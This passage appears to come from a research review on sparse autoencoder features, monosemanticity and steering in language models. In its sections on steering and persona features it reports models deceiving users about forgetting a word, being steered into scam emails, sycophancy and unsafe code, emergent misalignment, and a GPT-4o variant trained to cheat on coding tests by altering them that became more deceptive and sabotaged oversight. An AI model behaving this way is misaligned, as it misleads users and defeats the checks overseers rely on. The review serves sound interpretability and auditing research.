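Towards Monosemanticity treats human judgement as its most reliable test. Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. Many neurons look monosemantic if one reads only the texts that activate them most, so Jermyn also saw examples from weaker activations. Each rating covered Jermyn's confidence in an interpretation, how specific the interpretation was, and how well it fitted both the activating text and the logit weights. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons, which means that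 Jermyn typically couldn't form any hypothesis about a neuron.

The difference is very large, but the sample is small. One person rated all 412 activation ranges, which came from 162 features and neurons. Ratings were less consistent for weaker activations. Bricken and colleagues suggest this might be because a feature's direction lies at a slight angle to the ideal one, and they warn elsewhere that "some polysemanticity may be hiding in low activations".

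To cover more features, the researchers had Anthropic's model Claude write an explanation of each one from examples. In a separate conversation, Claude used only this explanation to predict the feature's activation on new text. The predictions were better for features than for neurons. However, half of the test examples came from text chosen to activate the feature. When the researchers reweighted the results to match ordinary text, many features scored close to zero. They think this reweighted score is misleading for features that are almost always inactive, because even a few false alarms lower it sharply. An explanation can therefore describe a feature's strong activations well and still be a poor guide to when the feature will be active in ordinary text.

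A feature can also score well on this test even if we learn little about the model from it. Features from a copy of the model with shuffled weights had a higher median score, largely because many of them respond to a single token.

The test of logit weights is more relevant to steering because it concerns a feature's effect on the output. Claude received an explanation of a feature and 100 tokens. Half were chosen at random and half came from the tokens that the feature promotes most, excluding the top few, which had helped to produce the explanation. Claude then judged whether each token would plausibly come next after the feature was active. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Claude averaged 74% for features and 58% for neurons, and the median for neurons was 53%.

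An explanation of a feature thus helps predict the feature's effects, and helps much more than an explanation of a neuron does. But Claude still got about a quarter of the answers wrong, even in a model where the path from feature to output is almost linear. Some of these errors may be Claude's own, and others may come from features that promote tokens unrelated to their explanations, but the average doesn't separate the two.

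The two language models also have similar features beyond the chosen ones. For each feature in the first model, Bricken and colleagues found the feature in the second whose activations matched it best. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they did the same for neurons. The most extreme mismatch between activations and logit weights was in a pair of features that detect an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS One*. Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights were negatively correlated. Both features strongly promote the full stop that follows the abbreviation in citations, and their other weights appear to be interference.

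Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, trained an SAE on another one-layer model and found that a significant fraction of its features were interpretable. In a commentary published with the paper, Nanda reports that 92% of the decoder directions were spread over more than ten neurons. But more than half of the features were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, and almost all of these shared nearly the same encoder direction, which Nanda couldn't interpret.

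### How much of the layer the features cover

Bricken and colleagues also measured how much of the MLP's contribution to the model survives when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations. Let L be the model's normal prediction loss, L₀ its loss with the MLP's activations set to zero, and L_SAE its loss with the reconstruction in their place. The share of the MLP's contribution that the SAE recovers is

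(L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L)

This was 79% for the SAE with 4,096 features and 94.5% for the largest SAE, which had 131,072. The researchers think these percentages are overestimates, because a model whose MLP has suddenly been switched off may be an especially poor baseline. In informal experiments, they got similarly high percentages by training a new model with a much smaller MLP.

Recovering a high percentage of the loss would not establish monosemanticity. Since the activations in this layer are never negative, an SAE with 512 features could copy each neuron into one feature and write it back unchanged. It would recover 100% of the loss, but its features would be as polysemantic as the neurons. If most of the features contributing to the 79% are interpretable, then the interpretable features capture more than a negligible part of what the layer does. The human ratings support this condition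 for typical features, but they don't measure how much of the 79% comes from the features that are hardest to interpret.

### Parallel work in deeper models

A month earlier, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, had reported similar results for models with more than one layer. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M (6 layers) and Pythia-410M (24 layers). Unlike Anthropic's SAEs, theirs use the same direction to detect a feature and to write it back.

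To measure interpretability, Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 describe each feature and GPT-3.5 predict the feature's activations from that description. In the early layers of Pythia-70M, SAE features scored far higher than individual coordinates of the residual stream, random directions, and directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). The advantage shrank with depth, and by layer 4 SAE features scored about the same as ICA directions. In the final layer, they scored barely better than the alternatives.

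The paper also lists the first five features of one SAE in their arbitrary order, which is a less selective sample than the best examples. Their interpretability scores, which are correlations between predicted and actual activations, range from −0.11 to 0.57. The highest-scoring feature responds to the number 5 but also, according to GPT-4's description, more weakly to personal names and some nouns, so a high score evidently does not guarantee monosemanticity.

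Cunningham and colleagues ran a causal test using sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which a capable model completes with "Bob". They replaced Bob with another name, such as Vanessa, ran Pythia-410M on the altered sentence and recorded the feature activations. They then ran the model on the original sentence and clamped a chosen set of features to the recorded values.

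The researchers measured how far the edited model's next-token probabilities remained from those for the sentence about Vanessa, and an algorithm ranked the features by how much replacing each one brought them closer. In a middle layer, getting equally close took fewer replacements and a smaller total edit with SAE features than with PCA components. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage.

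The result is better evidence of precision than the Arabic samples. An edit that promoted "Vanessa" but disturbed other likely next words would have scored worse, because the score depends on the whole probability distribution. But the test covers one simple task and a single next word, and the researchers chose the features for that task. They compared these features with PCA components, which nobody had selected for the concept, rather than with a probe or a difference-in-means vector. They expected the result to extend to similar tasks but said they would need more work to confirm this.

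Their SAEs also left out much information. Replacing the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with their reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the prediction loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. The edit in the causal test avoids most of this damage because it keeps the reconstruction error.

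In a smaller case study, they ablated a feature that responds to apostrophes and found that the model's score for "s" as the next token fell the most, as expected from words like "let's". The feature did not respond to every apostrophe, and separate features covered those in words like "I'll" and "don't", much as several features in the Anthropic model shared Arabic script.

### How the citation widened

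Bricken and colleagues use "disentanglement" mainly as the name of a neighbouring field. They say this field usually looks for as many factors as a representation has dimensions, whereas superposition implies that there are more. They argue that forcing a model to disentangle its own dimensions would usually hurt its performance, because it would have to discard many of the concepts it stores. An SAE avoids this by creating a second, wider representation. The paper doesn't use a measure such as DCI-ES to test whether that representation is disentangled.

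Cunningham and colleagues made some of the broader claims that same year, concluding that SAEs are a scalable approach to "disentangling" a model's features from superposition and could make targeted editing easier. The summary of *Towards Monosemanticity* lists steering as one of the results, with the Arabic and base64 features as examples. Anthropic's blog post about the paper, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, goes further, saying that features "offer a targeted way to steer models". The experiments support the claim that activating certain features changes the output predictably, but "targeted" also suggests that other behaviour stays the same, which the experiments did not measure.

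The comparison with neurons also disappeared. In 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* summarized the earlier result by saying that SAEs "could recover monosemantic features" from a small model. By 2026, introductions often combined this wording with talk of disentanglement. For example, *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) cites the 2023 paper for the success of SAEs and describes them as "disentangling" activations into monosemantic features.

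Even critics of the method repeat the stronger version of the claim. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) report that steering was fragile in their experiments on Llama 3.1. Yet they cite Bricken and colleagues for the idea that SAEs can disentangle what superposition has mixed together, then describe a one-to-one mapping in which each concept has its own SAE unit and can be controlled through it. Such a mapping was already doubtful in 2023, because Bricken and colleagues had found multiple features for Arabic script and for base64.

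Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, cite both 2023 papers for "approximately monosemantic" features and infer that a steering direction built from a few of these should be "less entangled with unrelated attributes" than a difference-in-means vector. They choose features by what they detect, taking those whose average activation differs most between target and neutral text, and sum their decoder directions. Their inference is plausible but remains an assumption in their study, because neither 2023 paper compared SAE features with difference-in-means vectors, and their own main comparison, which is about when to steer, deliberately uses the same direction throughout.

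Other recent papers question whether interpretability leads to control. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) say that much SAE steering assumes it does, but they find only a weak association between the two. Jørgensen and Hansen distinguish the evidence that features are more monosemantic than neurons from the features' usefulness for steering, which they call disputed.

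The original comparison with neurons has some support in a larger model. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) compares removing concepts from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, by suppressing SAE features and by suppressing the model's original units. Partial suppression, based on the distribution of activations, worked better on SAE features in 38 of 40 comparisons. Complete suppression worked better on features in only 19 of 40, so the benefit of using features depended heavily on the method of suppression.

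## Steering demonstrations in large models

*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports more than a dozen features that worked for steering Claude 3 Sonnet. Steering could have failed even if the features were easy to interpret, because half of Sonnet's layers come after the SAE, and any of them could cancel an edit or change its effect unexpectedly. In the one-layer model of *Towards Monosemanticity*, by contrast, features acted on the output almost directly.

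### Finding features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer for their SAEs because they expected to find abstract concepts there. They trained the SAEs on text that resembled Sonnet's pretraining data and included no chat-formatted conversations, although they steered the model in such conversations.

To find a feature for a concept, the researchers usually ran the model on a prompt about it and looked at which features were most active. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active feature was the one they named after the bridge. The next four responded to the word "bridge" in several languages, to phrases containing "Golden Gate", to "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and to landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Often the most active features responded only to syntax or punctuation. In those cases, the researchers used several prompts,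 kept the features active on all of them, and discarded any also active on contrasting prompts. Claude models wrote a short label for each feature from the text that activated it, which made the search much faster.

These labels describe when a feature is active. As a check, Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rated about 1,000 activations of each of four features on a scale from 0 (irrelevant to the label) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations matched the labels well, and weak ones matched less well. The bridge feature, for example, was weakly active on other bridges and tourist attractions. An online commentary, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that naming features after their strongest examples gives a false sense of security, because most of the text that activates the bridge feature is unrelated to the Golden Gate Bridge. This matters more for ablating the feature,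 which would also change how the model processes that unrelated text, than for clamping it to a high value.

### The clamping experiments

The strengths in this table are multiples of the feature's maximum activation on the training data.

| Feature | Strength | Task | Normal output | Steered output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transit infrastructure | 5 | Say how to get to a nearby shop | Walk | Walk across the bridge |
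| Addition | 5 | Give the output of code that multiplies 1 by 2 | 2 | 3, explained as a sum |
| Unsafe code | 5 | Write a short C program | Correct memory handling | Reserves one byte too few and never frees the memory |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | Respond to a user who claims to have coined "Stop and smell the roses" | Corrects the user | Calls the user an unmatched genius |
| Scam emails | 10 | Write an email asking for money | Refuses | Asks for $1,000,000 |
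| AI assistant | −2 | Say who it is | An AI made by Anthropic | A person who is here to help |

The first two rows come closest to targeted control. The directions to the shop stay short and still recommend walking. In the addition example, the model still explains the code in an orderly way and gets only the operation wrong. In both cases a reader can see what the edit left unchanged, which was impossible when the one-layer model switched to Arabic.

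The researchers studied a feature for code errors more thoroughly. It was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It also responded to division by zero and other invalid operations. When the input was correct code and they clamped the feature to 3 times its maximum activation, the model produced an error message. When the input contained the misspelled name and they clamped the feature to −5 times its maximum, the model gave the output that the correct program would have produced. With one more prompt marker at the end of the input, it rewrote the function without the mistake, although the researchers call this result "somewhat delicate". These opposite effects are stronger evidence than a single effect would be, because general damage to the model would be unlikely to make it ignore a bug.

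In an experiment on deception, a user asks the model to forget a word. The model can't do this, but it normally claims it has. When the researchers clamped a feature for internal conflict to twice its maximum activation before the final reply, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. Clamping a different feature, for openness and honesty, also produced an accurate answer. Since either edit changes the behaviour, success with one feature doesn't show that it is the model's feature for honesty.

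The bridge feature became much better known than the others. When it was set to 10 times its maximum activation, the model started to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Days after the paper came out in May 2024, Anthropic let the public use a version of Sonnet with this feature turned up. Anthropic says in its announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, that the model's responses begin to focus on the bridge. In a blog post with the same title, Willison describes asking for pet pelican names and getting "Golden Gate" as the first suggestion.

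In the public version, the effect also appeared on prompts that Anthropic had not chosen. The researchers applied their clamps at every token, whatever the topic, so the bridge appeared even in answers where nobody wanted it. It is harder to explain why the concept would change how the model described itself, since a person can think about a bridge constantly without claiming to be one.

### What the researchers claimed

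Templeton and colleagues call the steering results compelling evidence that their interpretations match how the model uses the features. They say they wanted to establish that features have the expected causal effect, not to improve steering. They write that the work doesn't show any feature to be "*actually* useful for safety" and that many are only plausibly so. They warn that a feature's effects could differ from what its activations suggest, although they had seen no evidence of this.

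They ran one small comparison between steering with features and steering with difference-in-means vectors, using seven features that had already steered the model successfully and that they could find from one or two example texts. They computed a vector for each concept from similar examples and adjusted its strength by hand. The vector worked about as well as the feature for two concepts, gender bias and agreement. For the other five, which included secrecy, sycophancy and code errors, only the feature was useful.

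Feature steering had already succeeded in all seven cases before the comparison began, so the vectors could at best match it. The vectors also came from very few examples, so they probably picked up incidental differences between the texts. The researchers acknowledge that with more examples such vectors may work as well as features or better, and *AxBench* later made that comparison. The 2024 result mainly supports the claim that feature steering is convenient, because once an SAE is trained, one or two prompts may be enough to find a usable direction.

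### Persona features in GPT-4o

Fine-tuning GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's chat models, to write insecure code can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, a known effect called emergent misalignment. OpenAI researchers used SAE steering to investigate it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They measured it with 44 prompts, including a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another model graded the answers for malice from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted grades of 4 and 5 as misaligned.

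Their SAE had 2.1 million features, 64 of them active on each token. They trained it on the middle layer of GPT-4o as it was before any chat training, and then used it to compare the chat model before and after the harmful fine-tuning. The search had four steps:

1. Run the original model and nine misaligned versions on the 44 prompts, and record each feature's average activation.
2. Rank the features by how much their activation rose after fine-tuning, and keep the top 1,000.
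3. Steer the original model with each of these at strength 0.4, and keep the 40 that cause the most misalignment. At this strength, the added vector is about 40% as long as a typical activation.
4. For each of the 40, try strengths from 0.05 to 0.75, choose the highest that leaves no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and keep the ten features that cause the most misalignment.

The strongest of the ten features ranked tenth by activation. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chat data it was most active on attempts to make a model drop its safeguards by playing a character. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. When they added its direction to the original GPT-4o, the model answered like a comically evil character. For instance, when asked to design a religion, it proposed one based on controlling other people. Subtracting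 the direction from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm or satire.

Wang and colleagues selected the ten features for their effect when added to the original model, so the suppression in other models is a separate and more convincing result. In another test, using the fine-tuning data, adding the toxic persona direction to the original model made it better at predicting the text of every bad-advice dataset and worse at predicting almost every good-advice dataset. This helps explain why fine-tuning on bad advice would strengthen the feature.

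The researchers suppressed the feature by subtracting the same vector at every token, including tokens where the feature was inactive. This can push the model away from malicious characters in general, whatever caused its misalignment, so the result does not show how much of the misalignment depended on the feature's own activity. Only ablating the feature would test that.

The study also measured several kinds of misbehaviour separately. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. No single feature reproduced the mix of misbehaviour found in any of the fine-tuned models. The features differ in their effects, but each effect is broad, as one would expect if each feature represents a type of character rather than a single behaviour.

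*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) later repeated the main result, applying a similar method to four models with publicly available weights. Steering with single features made aligned models misaligned in up to 62% of cases and brought misaligned models back close to their original rates. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined features at the opposite end of the ranking, which had become less active. Strengthening the feature whose activity had fallen most, which the researchers call an "assistant persona", reduced misalignment to below 1%, and no other feature realigned the models as strongly. Another post on the company's alignment blog describes "many" features that can steer models towards or away from misalignment, based on experiments OpenAI graded with GPT-5. As in the experiment on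 forgetting a word, quite different features can control the same behaviour.

### Steering as part of an audit

A company could use the same method to look for problems in a model before releasing it. Wang and colleagues tried something similar with a version of GPT-4o that they had trained to cheat on programming tasks, for example by altering the tests for its code. It scored 0% on the main misalignment measure, but it was more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight than a version trained without cheating. The toxic persona feature was also more active in it, which might have served as a warning.

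They then compared the two versions and steered the original GPT-4o with features that had become more active. A feature for deception made the model more likely to state answers confidently when it lacked the tools to find them. A feature for descriptions of crimes had the largest effect on sabotage of oversight. The toxic persona feature raised the scores for sabotage and for invented facts, but not the score for deception about tools, which shows that steering with a sinister feature doesn't always raise that score.

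The researchers call their main case relatively straightforward to audit. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, had prompts that produced it and a model that could grade it, and were comparing versions separated by only a brief period of fine-tuning. They still found the toxic persona feature and the three main sarcasm features among the top 100 when they ranked activations on the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts. But steering shows which features matter only if someone knows what behaviour to measure, so it can't yet reveal an unforeseen problem by itself.

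### A demonstration and a test

Most of these experiments support the claim that steering with a particular feature is sufficient to produce a particular behaviour on at least one prompt, at some strength. Premise 4 of the argument from disentanglement requires much more than this: selective control across the whole range of prompts where someone might use the feature. Successes can't establish that unless the researchers also report failures and measure the effects on other behaviour.

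*Scaling Monosemanticity* doesn't report how many features were clamped without success, so its examples are compatible with a high or a low failure rate. The persona study is more informative because it describes how 1,000 candidates were narrowed to ten, but it used the same prompts to select the ten and to measure the effects it reports. Suppose that steering with any of 1,000 features caused misaligned answers 5% of the time, and that each feature was tested once on each of 44 prompts. By chance alone, one or two features would probably produce at least eight misaligned answers, a rate of 18%. Such selection can make a weak effect look stronger than it is, but it couldn't plausibly produce a rate like the 62% that Vetter and colleagues report.

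Steering results are also stronger evidence for a feature's label when someone predicted them. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was active on discussions of gender bias in professions. When the researchers clamped it to 5 times its maximum and had the model complete a sentence about a nurse, the output changed from a mixture of "he" and "she" to only female pronouns, and included a remark that nursing has historically been a female-dominated profession. The researchers consider this consistent with the label. But a feature for awareness of bias might just as reasonably have made the pronouns more balanced, which would also have seemed consistent with the label.

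Checks on other behaviour were limited. The persona study's cap on incoherent answers guards against general damage, but a model can stay coherent and still get worse at arithmetic or refuse harmless requests more often. Anthropic later measured side effects on social bias, which tests selectivity much more directly.

Steering demonstrations also need a control, such as a random direction of the same length. In the scam email example, the prompt already asked for an email requesting money, so any edit that weakened the model's tendency to refuse might have produced something similar. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) calls a matched random control "mandatory" for its claims about personas and lists it among its additions to earlier work, including the persona study. The control matters less for the code-error results, because a random edit is unlikely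 to produce opposite and appropriate effects in the two directions.

Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the original experiments because Claude 3 Sonnet's weights are not public. Ronge and colleagues instead tried to reproduce the main results in Meta's open model Llama 3.1-8B, using publicly available SAEs. They reproduced the basic demonstration, extracting recognisable features and steering with them. But the results depended heavily on the layer, steering strength and context, and features for similar themes were hard to tell apart. These failures don't show that the same features would fail in Sonnet, because the study used a smaller model and different SAEs, and they acknowledge assuming that similar features arise in different models.

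They also point out that Anthropic proposes steering as a way to control models and uses it as the main check on labels that another model wrote from activating text alone. If steering with a feature works only at the right layer and strength, a failure could mean that the label is wrong or that the researcher hasn't found the right settings.

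## Whether one feature matches one concept

Premises 1 and 2 of the argument require each feature to stand for one concept and each concept to have one feature. The base64 features in *Towards Monosemanticity* are evidence against the second requirement.

### Feature splitting

The number of base64 features depends on the width of the SAE. An SAE with 512 features has one, an SAE with 4,096 has three and an SAE with 16,384 has many more. Together, the three cover about the same tokens as the single one, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. One of the three responds mainly to letters in base64 and another mainly to digits. The third responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text. It seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it was especially active on "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces.

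Split features can also differ in what they promote. A feature in the smallest SAE responds to "the" in mathematical prose and promotes general words such as "denominator" and "theorem". In the SAE with 16,384 features, a version for machine learning promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and one for abstract algebra promotes "quotient" and "subgroup".

Bricken and colleagues offer a benign explanation for feature splitting. They conjecture that an SAE of unlimited width would return an idealised set of features, many of them in tight clusters with similar directions. A narrow SAE has to cover each cluster with one broad feature, which summarises what a wider SAE shows in detail. If so, choosing the "correct" number of features matters less than it might seem. Related features do have small angles between their directions, which is consistent with this conjecture. But features at one width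 may both split and merge at the next, so they don't form a neat tree.

Several levels of detail may be convenient for someone reading a model, but less so for someone who wants one control per concept, because no single SAE width is right for every concept. Removing base64 by ablation would require ablating all three features, as with the concept split across ten features earlier, and the SAE does not mark them as a group. Adding any one of them would probably make the model produce some kind of base64, since their directions are similar. Splitting therefore damages completeness more than monosemanticity, which fits the high disentanglement and low completeness that Mueller and colleagues measured.

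### Absorption

When a feature splits into several, the examples that one of them misses usually make sense once someone finds the others. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe a worse case, in which a feature for a general concept fails to activate on seemingly arbitrary examples. They studied the first letters of words because the right answer is known for every token. They mainly used Gemma-2-2B and Gemma Scope, a large set of SAEs that Google DeepMind published for that model.

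One of these SAEs, at layer 3, has a feature that detects tokens starting with S. Its F1 score is 0.81, where 1 is perfect and both false alarms and misses lower the score. But the feature is inactive on "short", even though the model can spell the word and a linear probe on the same activation identifies the S. A feature for the word "short" is active instead. Its decoder direction has only about a fifth of the main feature's cosine similarity with the probe, but it is about five times as active on this token as the main feature is on tokens where it is active, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

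The researchers tested whether this affected the model's output by asking it for the first letter of "short" and ablating features one at a time. Ablating the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for S far more than ablating any other. This large effect disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from the feature and repeated the test, which showed that the "short" feature had absorbed the more general concept of starting with S.

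The sparsity penalty explains why. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and q the direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The activation is p for other words that start with S and p + q for "short". It is never q alone. Two different SAEs can reconstruct both cases perfectly:

| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder weights | w₁ = p, w₂ = q | w₁ = p − q, w₂ = q |
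| Decoder directions | d₁ = p, d₂ = q | d₁ = p, d₂ = p + q |
| Feature values on p | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Feature values on p + q | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| L1 penalty on p + q | 2 | 1 |

Absorption halves the penalty on "short" at no cost in accuracy. If the penalty also counts the length of d₂, as in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the second figure becomes √2, or about 1.41, which is still less than 2. Chanin and colleagues prove that partial absorption helps too. If δ runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full), the expected penalty is

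P(short) · (2 − δ) + P(other S words)

so any increase in δ lowers the loss as long as "short" sometimes occurs. In a small simulation with four concepts, the SAE recovered all four exactly when they were independent. When one could occur only alongside another, absorption appeared. A weaker form remained when the specific concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time. The general feature then had a value of 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present.

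Absorption appeared in every SAE tested on a language model, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general feature doesn't activate at all and one other feature clearly dominates. Changing L0 didn't solve the problem. Letter features in sparser SAEs had few false alarms but many misses, and those in denser SAEs had the reverse.

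The effect of absorption on steering depends on the edit. In the example, the general feature's decoder direction is still exactly p, so adding it works as well as it would without absorption. But ablating the general feature does nothing on "short", where its value is already zero, and ablating the specific feature removes both p and q. A similar gap would be more serious in a feature for deception, which could fail to activate on exactly the kinds of deception that have their own features.

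### Hedging

Absorption gets worse with width, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with too few features also mixes related concepts, for a different reason. When the SAE has no room for a second concept, including part of that concept in an existing feature lowers the reconstruction error. They call this hedging.

Take p and q again, but give the SAE only one feature, with the same unit direction for detecting and writing. Suppose that the activation is p 30% of the time, p + q 10% of the time and otherwise zero. If the feature's direction is p, it reconstructs p perfectly but misses all of q, which gives an average squared error of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Now tilt the direction to 0.957p + 0.290q. The error rises from 0 to 0.084 on p but falls from 1 to 0.445 on p + q. The average is

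0.3 × 0.084 + 0.1 × 0.445 ≈ 0.07

so training favours the mixed direction. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this, because the feature is active on the same activations either way.

In the paper's simulations, a feature also took on part of a second concept when that concept was merely correlated with its own, without a strict hierarchy between them. A strong enough penalty could prevent this. When the two concepts tended not to occur together, the feature took on a negative part of the second, and the penalty didn't help.

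Unlike absorption, hedging affects the decoder direction of the general feature, so it interferes with adding the feature as well as ablating it. Adding 10 units of the mixed feature above also adds 2.9 units of q. The edit would change both p and q even if the later layers could separate them perfectly.

To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to a trained SAE and trained it further. If the old features had been hedging, their decoder directions should shift along the new ones as the new features take over some of their content. They subtracted the shift along random directions and compared the result with the shift in an SAE that had the same extra training but no new features. In Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much greater in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, but still present at 65,536, the largest size they tried. When they added a single feature in one case,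 it came to respond to links to style sheets in web pages. The old feature whose decoder direction lost the largest component along the new one responds to "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links.

Widening an SAE therefore reduces hedging but increases absorption. The researchers expect hedging in nearly all SAEs on language models, because even very wide ones seem to miss some concepts and most concepts are correlated with others.

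### Concepts that need more than one dimension

Some concepts would not fit one feature even in an ideal SAE. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) studied the circles of weekdays and months mentioned earlier. They call a representation irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts, and breeds of dog might be parts that never occur together. A circle can't be split in either way, because each coordinate constrains the other and both are usually needed.

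The sparsity penalty spreads a circle over many features. Four features, one for each half of each axis, could reconstruct any point, but a point between the axes would need two of them at once, with activations adding up to as much as 1.41 on a circle of radius 1. A feature that points straight at the day needs an activation of only 1, so it incurs a smaller penalty. Engels and colleagues used this tendency to search for such concepts by grouping SAE features with similar decoder directions, reconstructing activations from one group at a time, and looking at the shapes. In GPT-2 they found weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century in circular order, and in Mistral 7B they found weekdays and months.

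They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly and 125 of 144 month questions. The researchers moved the day or month to another position on its circle and set the rest of that token's activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. A plane derived from the group of SAE features also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, its effect on weekday answers was 78% as large as that of a plane fitted to labelled examples.

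So the SAE had found the right plane, but controlling it took a group of features. A single direction can't represent "one day later" because, with seven days equally spaced on a circle, the step from Monday to Tuesday points 154 degrees away from the step from Thursday to Friday. Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday step to Thursday moves the activation back towards Wednesday.

It isn't clear how many concepts are like this. Engels and colleagues found few others that they could interpret, and were unsure whether such concepts are rare or their search missed them. Even the weekday circle may matter less in ordinary text than in date arithmetic. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" lies closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" does, but *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) reports that natural text seldom produces such in-between positions. The study took excerpts of web text ending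 in a weekday, swapped in each of the other six days, and subtracted the average over all seven versions. It concludes that context mainly shifts every day by the same vector instead of rotating one day towards the next. For most text, then, a separate feature for each day might be a reasonable description.

### Measuring monosemanticity

These mechanisms explain how a feature can fail to match one concept, but not how far the typical feature is from monosemantic. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni and colleagues compared SAE features with the original units of Gemma-2-2B on five labelled datasets. They first took the 80 units with the highest average activation for each concept and measured the overlap between these sets. About 38% of the top units were shared by all four parts of speech in the original model, compared with about 18% in an SAE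 with 16,000 features. A wider SAE had less overlap on every dataset.

Their main score compares the distributions of a unit's activation for different concepts. If f_c is the distribution for concept c, M is the average of these k distributions and H is entropy, the score is

D = √[(H(M) − (1/k) Σ_c H(f_c)) / log₂ k]

D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The averages over all units were:

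| Dataset | Original units | 16,000 features | 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| News topics | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Emotions | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Types of named entity | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The improvement is consistent, but D measures separability, which is not quite the same as monosemanticity. A unit that is weakly active on nouns, moderately on verbs and strongly on adjectives would score 1 if the three ranges didn't overlap. The researchers argue that such a unit may still count as monosemantic, but it responds to three concepts. The score is also biased towards rare features, because a unit scores 1 whenever all its activations belong to one concept. With four equally common concepts, a feature active on only two random texts would score 1 by chance a quarter of the time.

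Separability is still useful for removing a concept. Across models and datasets, it correlated at 0.77 with how selectively partial suppression removed the target. But zeroing the top features failed for parts of speech. In all four Gemma SAEs, it reduced accuracy on the target no more than on the other parts of speech, as one might expect when they share so many top features.

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, used a more demanding test. They collected 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In half, the word has the same meaning in both, and in half it has different meanings, as with "space" in "outer space" and "the space between his teeth". Ideally, the most active feature on the word would be the same in the first kind of pair and different in the second. The results for three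 publicly available SAEs were:

| Model | Same top feature when the meaning is the same | Same top feature when the meaning differs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 62% | 66% |
| Pythia-70M | 72% | 68% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 74% | 70% | 52% |

Guessing gives 50%, so in two of the three SAEs the top feature carried almost no information about which meaning was intended. This doesn't prove that the features are polysemantic, because the top feature might respond to the word itself, whatever it means, while another feature carries the meaning. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the most active feature may reflect something unrelated to meaning. Their test mainly casts doubt on finding features by looking at what is most active on a word, as Templeton and colleagues often did.

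Minegishi and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 small, and those with plain ReLU had a higher F1 score than those with JumpReLU or TopK, newer designs meant to improve the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. Accuracy stopped improving at an expansion factor of about 64.

All these tests cover only concepts that someone has labelled. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score that needs no labels, so it could in principle cover the thousands of features that have no labelled dataset.

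### Single features as detectors

Sparse probing measures how well a few features can detect a labelled concept. Researchers pick the k features whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, then train a linear probe on only those. With k = 1, the probe directly tests whether the concept has a feature of its own. With larger k, it can also reveal splitting. For words that start with L, *A is for Absorption* found a clear jump in F1 from k = 1 to k = 2 in one SAE, because that SAE had separate features for upper and lower case.

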